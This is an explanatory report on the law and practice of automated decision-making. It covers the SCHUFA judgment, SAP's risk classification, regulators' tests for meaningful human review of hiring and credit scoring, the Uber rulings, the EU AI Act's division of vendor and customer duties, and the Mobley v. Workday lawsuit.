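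Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ took the matter to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

The Court examined three conditions. First, there had to be a decision, which the Court read broadly enough to include calculating a probability about a person. Second, the processing had to be solely automated, and producing the score clearly was, because it is a form of profiling. Third, the result had to affect the person seriously. Here the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' account that, in practice, banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient.

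The score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The Court saw that accepting SCHUFA's argument would leave nobody answerable for how the score was calculated, which was the step that mattered most. The bank would owe OQ an explanation but couldn't give one, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would owe her no explanation of an automated decision because, on its argument, it hadn't taken one. The argument did have some basis, since the bank sends the refusal and can ignore the score.

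The judgment also settled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation breaks it even if the person never objects. In Barczentewicz's analysis, the Council preserved this approach by returning to the older wording. The prohibition has exceptions, and the Wiesbaden court doubted whether a provision of German law on scoring could count as one. The Court of Justice left that for the national judges to check.

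The legal position of a company that sells scores depends on how its customers use them. Suppose a company sells the same tenant score to two landlords. One refuses everyone below 600 points, and the other reads references, talks to applicants and occasionally looks at the score. By the Court's reasoning, the company takes automated decisions about the first landlord's applicants but probably not about the second's. The company may not know how each landlord uses the score. It also has no contract with the applicants, which makes the contract exception hard to use.

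A company that supplies scores can ask customers how they use them, forbid fixed cut-offs in its terms, or accept that it is making decisions and build the safeguards itself. The first two options are cheaper, but they work only if customers answer truthfully and follow the terms. I expect a careful vendor to choose the third for any score that customers typically use as a pass-or-fail test.

The judgment concerned a credit agency that calculated scores itself and passed them to others. When a vendor's software runs on a customer's behalf, using the customer's data, the customer will normally answer for the decision. The Court also didn't define "strongly", which leaves a wide range unclear between settling 10% of cases, which is surely too little for a score to qualify, and settling 99%, which is surely enough. UK courts may take the judgment into account, though it does not bind them.

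### SAP's classification and the exclusion of recommender systems

SAP's 2023 handbook has its own test, which determines how closely the company examines an AI project before building it. As Lombana Diaz and Welsch set it out, a team first checks whether the use case crosses one of SAP's "red lines", such as manipulating people or identifying individuals in anonymised data. If so, the team must stop. Otherwise it works through a series of questions about risk:

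- Does the system process personal data, and is any of it sensitive?
- Could it harm people's wellbeing or restrict their fundamental rights?
- Does it make fully or partially automated decisions, including ones without human intervention or supervision?
- Does it belong to a high-risk field, such as employment, healthcare, law enforcement, or public or private services?

Automated decision-making makes a use case high-risk. The AI ethics steering committee must then assess it before the team can develop it further or sell it, and may require changes. Standard cases need only a self-assessment by the team.

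SAP's test differs from the SCHUFA judgment in excluding "any recommender system". A credit score is at most a recommendation that a bank refuse a loan, so SCHUFA could have answered "no" to SAP's question on the same grounds it gave in court. The word "any" makes this worse because the exclusion applies no matter how much customers rely on the recommendation.

SAP's other questions cover many of the tools that this exclusion leaves out. A tool that recommends whom to reject for a job is high-risk because it falls under employment, whether or not it makes the decision. A credit score would probably fall under private services, and could harm people's wellbeing in any case. The exclusion matters most for tools outside the listed fields whose effects on people are easy to miss. One example might be a feature that recommends which self-employed suppliers a company should stop ordering from.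 The team may think of it as purchasing software, answer "no" to every question and never send it to the committee.

The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the handbook's own reasoning. SAP based its criteria on AI that has already harmed people, and its example is Amazon's discriminatory recruiting tool, which was a recommender. According to Reuters, which revealed the problem in 2018, the tool gave applicants one to five stars, and recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them alone.

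A second gap concerns systems that follow rules written by experts. SAP counts these as AI, but the handbook calls for risk assessments specifically on systems that learn from data. A rule that rejects every applicant without a driving licence could therefore avoid the assessment, even though the decision is solely automated and affects a person's job prospects. DPP-350 would still apply to the rule.

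SAP's question would be better without the exclusion and with a focus on what happens to people who receive poor scores from the system. If customers nearly always refuse them, the committee should see the case. The team may not know this before launch, but it can look at how customers use similar products and whether its own design makes the score hard to ignore.

### The incentive to call software "decision support"

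Vendors and customers both have reasons to describe a product as a recommendation tool, and doing so can be as easy as putting "suggested" in front of "rejection" on a screen. In the EU, that description can exempt them from a ban. In the UK and California, it can exempt them from having to provide safeguards, notices and opt-outs. At SAP, it removes one of the reasons for a committee review.

Some evidence suggests that organisations prefer not to label their systems as automated decision-making. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, compared with 10% among large firms. The ICO adds that many organisations classify their systems as "AI-enabled analytics" or "decision support" instead.

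The ICO infers that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems keep some human involvement, and it doesn't accuse these organisations of avoiding the law. Its inference is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it, because an employer could truthfully report that a person is involved whether its recruiters read every file or just click "confirm all". The 1% figure measures how businesses describe their systems, so I wouldn't use it to estimate how many people software has rejected.

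The definition matters a great deal in financial services. The impact assessment also cites Bank of England figures for 2024, when 75% of UK financial firms used AI and 55% of their AI applications involved automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Nearly all of the applications involving automated decision-making therefore fall between software that acts entirely alone and software that only informs, where a label most influences how people classify a system.

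Figures on checking are similarly inconclusive. Among organisations that had adopted AI, 84% reported checking its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight at all. If the 67% are part of the 84%, about one adopter in six checks outputs but not to a significant degree. Some of these systems are not involved in decisions about people. For those that are, a decision may still count as solely automated if the checking is light.

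The vendor chooses the label before release, but whether it is accurate depends on how the customer later uses the feature. The label is often accurate. A vendor may sincerely intend for a recruiter to decide, and a feature that helps her read 2,000 applications more carefully is better than one that rejects people by itself.

The UK's reform may weaken the incentive to relabel solely automated decisions. When the law banned most of them, an organisation that admitted to making one might have had to switch the feature off. Now it can admit to it and provide the safeguards, which may be cheaper than paying recruiters to look at every case. Organisations in the EU still have a stronger incentive to relabel, although the SCHUFA ruling has made relabelling less reliable there.

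### The hiring feature in two configurations

The hiring feature from the earlier example receives 2,000 applications a day and proposes to reject 600. Suppose the vendor gives customers a setting called "send automatically".

With the setting on, the software emails all 600 refusals without anyone looking at them. The answer to all four questions is "yes" because the software makes a decision about a person, that person loses a chance at a job, and no human takes part. An EU employer needs one of the three exceptions, and only the contract exception has much chance of applying. A UK employer may use the feature with safeguards if the feature doesn't depend on sensitive data. At SAP, the feature would be high-risk both as automated decision-making and as employment software, and DPP-350 would require it to allow human intervention.

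With the setting off, the 600 names go into a queue marked "suggest rejection", and a recruiter has to confirm them. The first three answers are unchanged, because the applicants still lose their chance at the job. The fourth depends on how the recruiter reviews them. If she confirms the whole queue in 20 minutes, she has spent two seconds on each person, which is hard to call meaningful involvement. If she opens the files, considers things the software didn't and changes results when she disagrees, she is making the decisions.

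How often the recruiter agrees with the software is not enough to determine whether she is following the score or reaching the same conclusion independently. In this example, 570 of the 600 proposed rejections are correct, so even a perfect recruiter would confirm 95% of them. A high rate of agreement is still a reason to look more closely, and in SCHUFA it mattered that banks followed a bad score in almost all cases. Better evidence is whether she sees the application before the score, and how long she spends on it.

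A team should classify a feature by whichever available configuration triggers the strictest requirements, even though DPP-350, as worded, does not cover the feature while the relevant setting is off. Customers can change a setting in seconds, and the vendor can't add an override that quickly.

The requirement may also cover some of the other 1,400 applicants, although the software hasn't proposed to reject any of them. If it ranks them and the recruiter has time to read only the top 100, the remaining 1,300 will hear nothing or get a polite refusal when the post is filled. The software never displays a decision about them, but under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the ranking itself could count as one because the recruiter relies on it so heavily that she never opens their files.

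## What makes human intervention meaningful

To decide whether human intervention is meaningful, data protection authorities ask whether the reviewer could influence the decision about each person and whether she really considered it. A recruiter who clicks "confirm all" on 600 proposed rejections hasn't considered any of the applicants. The authorities' guidance implies that a reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome, the competence to judge it, the facts of the case beyond the score, enough time, and freedom to disagree without penalty. She must also act before the decision takes effect.

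### Where the conditions come from

The oldest source is WP251, a set of guidelines on automated decisions that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, the European Data Protection Board, in which those authorities now cooperate, endorsed it in May 2018. WP251 was meant to stop organisations from escaping Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Under WP251, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

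The UK regulator's current text, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), is a chapter of the draft guidance of 31 March and sets out five criteria for meaningful intervention. The person should review the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about someone, and organisations to record how the reviewers were involved.

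California's test likewise requires a competent person who considers other relevant information and has the authority to make or change the decision based on her own analysis. A tool whose use meets this test falls outside the state's rules.

The conditions about time and penalties come from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), and appear in none of these three texts. The AP drafted *Meaningful Human Intervention* to turn WP251 into questions that an organisation can ask about its own process. It published the final version on 23 July 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*).

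| Condition | WP251 | UK draft | California | Dutch consultation draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in practice as well as on paper |
| Competence | Yes | Yes, including the system's limits and risks | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Yes, if necessary shared across a team |
| Facts beyond the score | All relevant data | Data and factors behind the decision | Any other relevant information | All relevant factors, including ones the software ignores |
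| Enough time | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Influence before the decision takes effect | Implied | Yes | Implied | Yes |

The UK guidance may still change. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026 and plans to publish the final guidance in winter 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, dated 13 November 2026, still describes the guidance as "forthcoming".

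Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 (SI 2026/425) require the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The regulations place no new duties on businesses, as Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) explains, but courts will have to take the finished code into account, and so will the ICO when it enforces the law. The law firm expects the code in 2027. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO was collecting evidence on AI agents for the code until 20 November. For now, the March draft is the best guide to how the ICO will judge a review.

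### Authority and competence

A recruiter has authority if she can open a rejected application, change the result to "interview" and have the invitation go out. She lacks it if she can only comment, or if a reversal needs the signature of a manager who always approves the software's decision.

For the AP, a reviewer must be able to use their authority in practice, not just hold it on paper. In one of its examples, a manager receives an alert that an employee is underperforming and sees at once that the software has linked it to the wrong person. The manager has never been shown how to make changes in the system, so the error stands. The same problem would arise in hiring if a product had an override button but recruiters weren't trained to use it.

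A competent reviewer understands both the work involved in the decision and the tool. For example, a recruiter who has hired warehouse staff for years and knows that the model tends to misread foreign certificates is competent, but a temporary worker who has never hired anyone and knows only that green means good and red means bad is not. In 2023 an Austrian court required an organisation to train and instruct its reviewers so that they would not accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

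When no single person knows both the subject and the algorithm, the AP suggests a team of people who together know both. According to the AP, a reviewer with no insight into the algorithm would essentially have to redo the whole assessment. That is slow, but it makes review possible when a model is too complex to explain. For example, a recruiter who can't tell why the software gave an applicant 41 points can still read the application and decide for herself.

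Some respondents to the Dutch draft would reject that solution. According to the summary in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), they think meaningful intervention is impossible when nobody can explain the data and algorithms understandably. If they are right, better staffing could never take a hiring feature built on a model that nobody can explain outside Article 22. The AP's own draft, however, says that techniques for interpreting complex models are under development and may provide enough insight.

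### The facts of the case and the time to read them

A reviewer who sees only a name and a score has no other information to check the software's result against. To meet the condition, the recruiter needs the application itself and some way to fill gaps, such as phoning the applicant about an unexplained year. In the AP's examples of why reviewers need this information, software may flag a warehouse worker for clocking in late when a colleague would know the worker had a dentist's appointment, or treat an empty address field as suspicious when the person's address is confidential for their protection.

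The three official texts differ on what the reviewer must consider. Suppose an applicant attaches a letter explaining a career break, and the software ignores attachments. Under WP251 and California's definition, the recruiter should consider the letter because it is relevant. The UK draft refers to the data and factors "on which the decision was based", so a recruiter who checked only what the software had used might comply. In *Automated Decision Making* (2019), Binns and Gallo of the ICO's staff summarised UK and European guidance as requiring reviewers to weigh additional factors too. The draft's five criteria are not exhaustive, so the ICO could still expect this. A vendor should build for the broader reading, which takes little more than adding a link to the full application.

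Giving a reviewer more facts doesn't guarantee an independent judgment. The AP describes an algorithm that scores an applicant's leadership as a 9 based on their writing style. An interviewer who thought the applicant was a poor leader may doubt that impression, because a number looks more precise than a feeling based on experience.

The AP sets no minimum review time because the time needed depends on the decision. Checking whether a nurse has the legally required registration may take 30 seconds, while weighing an unusual career may take 20 minutes. An employer passes if it times recruiters on practice files, finds that they typically need five minutes per file, and hires enough recruiters to allow that time. It fails if it sets a quota of 300 files per eight-hour shift, which leaves 96 seconds per applicant even without breaks. Such quotas are one of the AP's main warning signs.

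### Freedom to disagree

A recruiter may have the authority, skill, facts and time to reverse a rejection and still be afraid to do it. Something similar happened in Polish public employment offices, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into profiles. Staff could correct a profile but rarely did. Their handbook told them that the system recorded every change, and a trainer who had helped design the tool warned them not to make corrections "because the Ministry will check it".

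The employer in the hiring example would fail in the same way if it ranked recruiters by how often they agreed with the software and based bonuses on the ranking. It would pass if it checked a mix of confirmed and reversed rejections and used the results for training. The AP wants reviewers to be able to make an honest mistake without punishment and the organisation to keep responsibility for the process, but it doesn't want reviewers to escape all consequences for bad decisions.

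An organization can also pressure reviewers to favor a particular result. In another of the AP's examples, an intermediary that handles insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide for the policyholder too often. A recruiter who may reverse only a set number of rejections each week is in a similar position. Once she reaches the limit, she no longer has the authority to reverse a rejection, however strong the next applicant is.

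### Before the decision takes effect

The ICO requires a person to be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while she can still change it. The hiring feature meets this requirement if it holds each refusal until a recruiter has decided. It fails if it sends the refusals at nine and she reads the files at two, because those decisions were solely automated. Her later review may still reverse some refusals, and the law may require such a review as a safeguard.

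The AP also considers intervention less meaningful when the reviewer only checks a finished result, especially if she can't see how the software reached it, because the decision has essentially already been made. A thorough analysis at that stage can still count as meaningful. Some consultation respondents went further and argued that an algorithm should never give a reviewer a final decision. On their view, the hiring feature should give the recruiter information about each applicant, such as years of experience or missing documents, without the label "suggest rejection".

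### Designers, samples and batches

The ICO does not count designing an automated system as human involvement in its decisions, because design happens long before the system makes any decision about a real applicant. A data scientist who sets the pass mark at 60 points influences thousands of rejections without considering any of the applicants individually or being able to change the outcome for any of them. Typing an applicant's details into the system doesn't count either if the software then makes the decision.

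One example in the draft seems to support the opposite view. A business decides which payment cards it accepts and its system applies the rule, which the ICO treats as a decision by the person who set the rule. An employer might say the same of a filter that rejects everyone without a driving licence, and the draft gives that argument some support, since the filter doesn't evaluate anyone in the way a scoring model does. But refusing a person a job is much more serious than refusing a type of card, so a vendor would be taking a risk if it relied on the card example to leave the override out of such a filter. DPP-350 would require an override anyway.

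Reviewing a sample of decisions provides meaningful human involvement only for the decisions in the sample. If a recruiter properly examines 60 of 600 proposed rejections, the other 540 have had none. The ICO draws this conclusion about ad hoc spot checks, and its reasoning applies equally to a carefully drawn random sample. It would apply even if the employer held all 600 rejections until the recruiter had found no errors in the sample. The sample would then be good evidence about the software's error rate, but nobody would have considered the other 540 rejections.

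The draft doesn't address batch confirmation, but its criteria apply to each decision about a person, so the sensible reading is that a recruiter may confirm decisions together if she has examined them separately. Suppose 40 applicants for a nursing post appear to lack the required registration. She opens each file, finds that two applicants are registered under a maiden name, and confirms the other 38 with one click. That should count as meaningful review, unlike sorting the queue by score and confirming the bottom 200. A "confirm all" button is therefore compatible with meaningful review if the product limits it to files the reviewer has opened, although opening a file doesn't prove that she read it.

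### The Uber and Ola judgments

In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for alleged fraud were not solely automated. Drivers in Britain and Portugal had sued over the deactivations. Uber's software had flagged the drivers, but the court accepted Uber's account that a specialist risk team investigated such cases and that two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account.

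The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that the work of its Kraków staff was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge these employees had, and the drivers had no chance to give their side before losing access to their accounts.

Requiring two people to agree is a weak safeguard if both look at the same flag and neither knows enough to question it. The lack of a hearing also matters, because a reviewer who never hears from the driver has little to go on except the software's output. Uber held the evidence but failed to show that the Kraków team's review was real, so the court did not have to find that the team was incompetent. An employer that relies on the claim that "two recruiters check every rejection" should therefore be able to support it with evidence such as training records and the files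 the recruiters consulted.

The court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. The quality of checks was less central to that dispute, as the district court had already found that Ola's system made deductions from drivers' earnings without a human decision. The Court of Appeal also treated Ola's fraud probability scores and earnings profiles as automated decision-making, so Ola had to explain them to the drivers.

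In a later and much larger case, the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had suspended accounts on suspicion of fraud and suspended or permanently closed accounts with low customer ratings. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case with the AP, wrote in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these decisions were automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being" (quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

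Uber disputes this. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, it said that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber has appealed, and no court had issued a final decision by 8 October, when the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* appeared.

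The fine is less useful than the 2023 judgment for working out how good a review must be, because the AP found no review to assess. It is more useful for working out when a review must happen. Even by Uber's account of the fraud cases, a person looked at the case before the permanent deactivation but not necessarily before the suspension, and a suspended driver already earns nothing through the app. A vendor should therefore check whether its product has a "temporary" or "pending" status that harms people before anyone reviews their case.

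### How strict should the conditions be?

Supporters of strict conditions fear that looser ones would let organisations avoid the law by appointing a token reviewer. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, told the AP in published comments that intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable", and that the mere presence of a person is not enough. There is some evidence for this concern in the ICO's draft impact assessment, which reports that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The conditions also depend on one another, so relaxing any of them can make the others ineffective. For example, a well-trained recruiter with full authority but only 96 seconds per file will mostly confirm the system's output.

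The first opposing argument is the cost of reviewers' time. In the hiring example, properly reviewing 600 proposed rejections a day at five minutes each takes 50 hours, 47.5 of which go to the 570 rejections that were right. Even if reviewers catch all 30 wrong ones, each correction takes 100 minutes of paid work. Review can also delay applicants' results. An employer with only two full-time reviewers can handle 192 files a day, so the queue grows by 408 a day and applicants wait weeks for an answer that, for most of them, is the same one the software produced on the first morning.

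Proving that human intervention is meaningful is a further burden. The law firm Slaughter and May expects organisations to need significant analysis, documentation and rigorous processes under the UK draft, even though the underlying law is more permissive. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, has ample records, yet it reported the AP's concern that meaningful intervention did not always follow its automated selections, or that the Belastingdienst could not yet demonstrate it. Collecting evidence can also discourage intervention. The Polish offices kept a complete log of corrections, and staff made so few partly because they feared that log.

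The AP accepts that adding a human reviewer doesn't always improve decisions, because reviewers have biases of their own and may distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. Some respondents to its consultation worried that reviewers would be blamed for errors because their names are on the decisions, even though errors often result from choices made higher up, such as buying a poor model. A reviewer's presence can also make the system look legitimate while making the people who chose it harder to hold to account.

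Much of this disagreement depends on what the review is for. If its purpose is accuracy, strict conditions are worthwhile only where reviewers catch errors, and an employer might do better to spend the 50 hours fixing the model. If its purpose is to make sure that a person has considered the applicant and can answer for the result, a token review does nothing to achieve that and misleads the applicant.

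The objections about cost therefore support fewer reviews more strongly than weaker ones. Where the law allows it, an employer can openly let the software decide clear cases, with the required safeguards, while its recruiters give unusual applications the time they need.

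## How duties are divided between the software vendor and its customer

The vendor builds the step at which a person can intervene, but the customer decides whether anyone uses it. In the hiring example, the vendor supplies the review queue and the override button, while the employer hires the recruiter, trains her and sets her daily workload. If the product has a "send automatically" setting, the employer can also remove her from the process with one click. If 30 qualified applicants are then rejected, the vendor can point to the override it supplied, while the employer can respond that the software proposed the rejections.

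### What the vendor must build: Article 14

The EU's AI Act gives both the vendor and the customer duties for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The vendor can do this with measures built into the product, measures it identifies for the customer to carry out, or both. For example, the vendor can build in an override button, but only the customer, as the reviewers' employer, can enforce a rule that nobody reviews files for more than two hours at a stretch.

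The vendor still has to identify which oversight measures it leaves to the customer. The online guide *EU AI Act human oversight* therefore treats both these measures and the ones built into the product as the vendor's responsibility. It adds that a written procedure for checking outputs doesn't satisfy Article 14 unless the system makes the check possible. On that reading, a vendor whose screen shows only a score can't comply by telling employers in the manual to review every applicant carefully.

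Under Article 14, the product must enable the people who oversee it to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret its output correctly
4. decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

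The list in Article 14 of the EU AI Act is close to the one in Microsoft's 2022 standard, except that Article 14 lists overriding and interrupting separately. A vendor would therefore struggle to defend a hiring feature that has only an emergency stop. The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" leaves some room for argument, but not much when each error denies a particular person a chance at a job.

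The duty on automation bias is weaker, because the vendor only has to make awareness of the bias possible. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises this uneven division of responsibility and argues that the focus on vendors doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a recruiter whose employer requires her to clear 300 files by the end of the day may know about automation bias and still confirm every recommendation.

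### What the customer must supply: Article 26

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the customer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. These duties overlap with the conditions for meaningful review in data protection law, so an employer can prepare for both at once. Article 26(2) doesn't mention time, but an employer that allows 96 seconds per file would have to argue that its recruiters still have the support they need.

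*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as evidence of oversight and assume it is enough. A chart shows who manages a recruiter, but not whether the recruiter can reverse a rejection or has learned how.

Customers must also follow the vendor's instructions for use, which gives those instructions some legal force. If they require a recruiter to open each application before confirming a rejection, an employer that skips this step breaks the law. Article 26 preserves the customer's freedom to organise its own resources, so the vendor can probably require that someone open each file, but not that the employer hire a set number of people to do it.

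A vendor could shift blame to its customers by writing strict instructions for a product designed for speed. If employers then use the "confirm all" button, as anyone would expect, the vendor can say that they ignored the manual. Article 14 is the main protection against this, since instructions can't make up for a design that encourages users to ignore them.

Under Article 25, a customer takes over the vendor's role if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies the system, or uses an ordinary tool for a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer that ranks applicants with a general document-search tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The European Union's amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, requires the original vendor to help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. The vendor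 is exempt from this requirement if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the tool into a high-risk system. One sentence in the product's terms can therefore leave an employer without help on duties it has little ability to meet, such as designing an override.

Switching on "send automatically" would probably not count as a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the vendor did not foresee or plan in its original assessment. The vendor built the setting, so it could hardly claim not to have foreseen its use. The vendor would therefore still be responsible for whether a recruiter can reverse a refusal with the setting on.

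### Hiring and credit systems, and the new dates

Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone uses of AI that count as high-risk. In employment, they include targeting job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, monitoring performance, and helping decide on promotions and dismissals. In credit, they include assessing people's creditworthiness or setting their credit score, except when the purpose is to detect fraud.

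A vendor may argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs into a standard format. The vendor must document that assessment before release. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so software that scores applicants on how well they are likely to perform remains high-risk even if it only makes recommendations. Calling a product "decision support" can take it outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but doesn't change its high-risk status under the Act. By contrast, a fixed filter that rejects applicants without a driving licence may fall under Article 22 because it rejects people by itself, but it probably isn't an AI system under the Act because people wrote all of its rules.

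The July amendment moved the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review names employment and credit assessment among the uses affected. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. A hiring feature inside a larger personnel suite doesn't get the 2028 date, because the suite isn't a product covered by that law. The amendment left the text of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

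It also kept a generous rule for older products. Systems on the market before the relevant date take on the duties only once their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor could release a hiring feature in November 2027, change it little and sell it to private employers for years without meeting Article 14. This would be harder for a cloud product that gains new features every two weeks, but it is unclear how many small changes add up to a significant one.

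### A certified company and a tested product

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to control its work with AI. One control covers how an organisation divides responsibilities with its suppliers and customers. The standard's guidance on responsible use also mentions reviewers with the authority to override a system's decisions. SAP considered the standard when it wrote version 3.0 of its ethics policy, and Microsoft holds a certificate for it.

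The certificate means that an auditor has examined the company's processes. The auditor may look at the records of a few products, but doesn't test whether a recruiter using the hiring feature can reverse a rejection. A certified vendor can therefore release a product with a broken override if its own process misses the fault.

The vendor's certificate does not cover the customer, so an employer that buys from a certified vendor still has to train its own recruiters. An unofficial guide for financial firms that use Microsoft's AI services warns that inheriting the platform's safeguards is not the same as running a programme for their own use of it.

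The European standards should come closer to a product test. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting them for the AI Act, including draft prEN 18229-1 on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the European Commission has listed a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a vendor that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. Neither a draft nor ISO/IEC 42001 provides that presumption. The July amendment cites the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. A vendor that wants to be ready by December 2027 should start from the wording of Article 14 and adjust its design when the standard is final.

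A finished standard won't settle every question about compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with requirements such as keeping overseers aware of their own bias. Under the Act, vendors of hiring and credit systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, with no outside assessor required.

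### What the vendors tell their customers

In its current policy, SAP promises "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the AI systems it delivers comply with its ethical principles. Customers are "solely responsible" for using those systems lawfully and within their intended purpose. Separate AI Terms specify each side's responsibilities and the permitted and prohibited uses, and further terms cover AI that SAP licenses from other companies.

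This is partly realistic, since SAP can't know whether a customer's recruiter reads the files in her queue. But the word "solely" protects SAP less than a customer might think. A contract can settle which company pays the other, but it can't release SAP from Article 14, and it doesn't bind a rejected applicant, who never signed it. The sentence also covers only the use of the system, not design faults such as the lack of a working override.

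The division of duties depends heavily on how the vendor describes the product's intended purpose. If that purpose is "to help recruiters prioritise applications", an employer that automatically rejects the bottom third is acting outside it and is solely responsible for that use. That seems fair if the employer had to build the automatic rejection itself, but much less fair if the vendor supplied a "reject bottom third" button.

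Microsoft's 2022 standard relies more on guidance. A5.3 requires the company to advise outside developers, and under A5.4, if another organisation is responsible for oversight, Microsoft must advise it on how to test whether the oversight works. Microsoft must also give customers documentation of a system's limitations and of the uses that need extra care. If evidence shows that a system isn't fit for one of its intended uses, Microsoft must either withdraw that use and tell current customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system. These duties give a careful employer more help than a clause about sole responsibility does, but employers can ignore the advice.

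The Deployer Chapter in Microsoft's revised standard does not fill this gap, because it sets rules only for Microsoft's own deployments. When Microsoft is the customer, its staff assess the provider's documentation for limitations, safeguards and monitoring features, review the risks of their deployment and add oversight. They also inform users about the application's limits and monitor performance and incidents after launch. An employer buying a hiring feature could follow the same procedure and ask, before signing, whether the log records who reversed a rejection and why.

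### *Mobley v. Workday*

An American lawsuit against Workday, which sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations, is testing whether a vendor can be liable for automated screening that its customers use. The case concerns liability for discrimination, not a duty to provide human review, but both depend on who makes the decision.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. He says he submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

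US federal discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argues that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which made it their agent. Workday argued that these laws don't cover software vendors. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the agency theory as plausible. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she made no finding that the software had rejected anyone. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

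Lin read the complaint as alleging that the software did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way", because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. She saw no basis in the law for treating delegation to software differently from delegation to a person. She also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges to employers who don't know it does this. Without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The EU Court of Justice had a similar concern about credit scores in SCHUFA.

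In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that she rejected Workday's objection that the tools might work differently for different employers. In her view, the applicants' shared injury was losing the chance to compete on equal terms. The article also quotes Workday as saying that its tools were used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, describes the 1.1 billion as applications processed, which would include successful ones. Either way, the number doesn't show how many applications the AI features scored.

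The court later brought two features from HiredScore, which Workday had acquired, into the case and ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled AI features, HR Dive reported. In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under that law a vendor is directly liable for its own part in regulated hiring activities. The plaintiffs don't have to establish first that a customer is liable.

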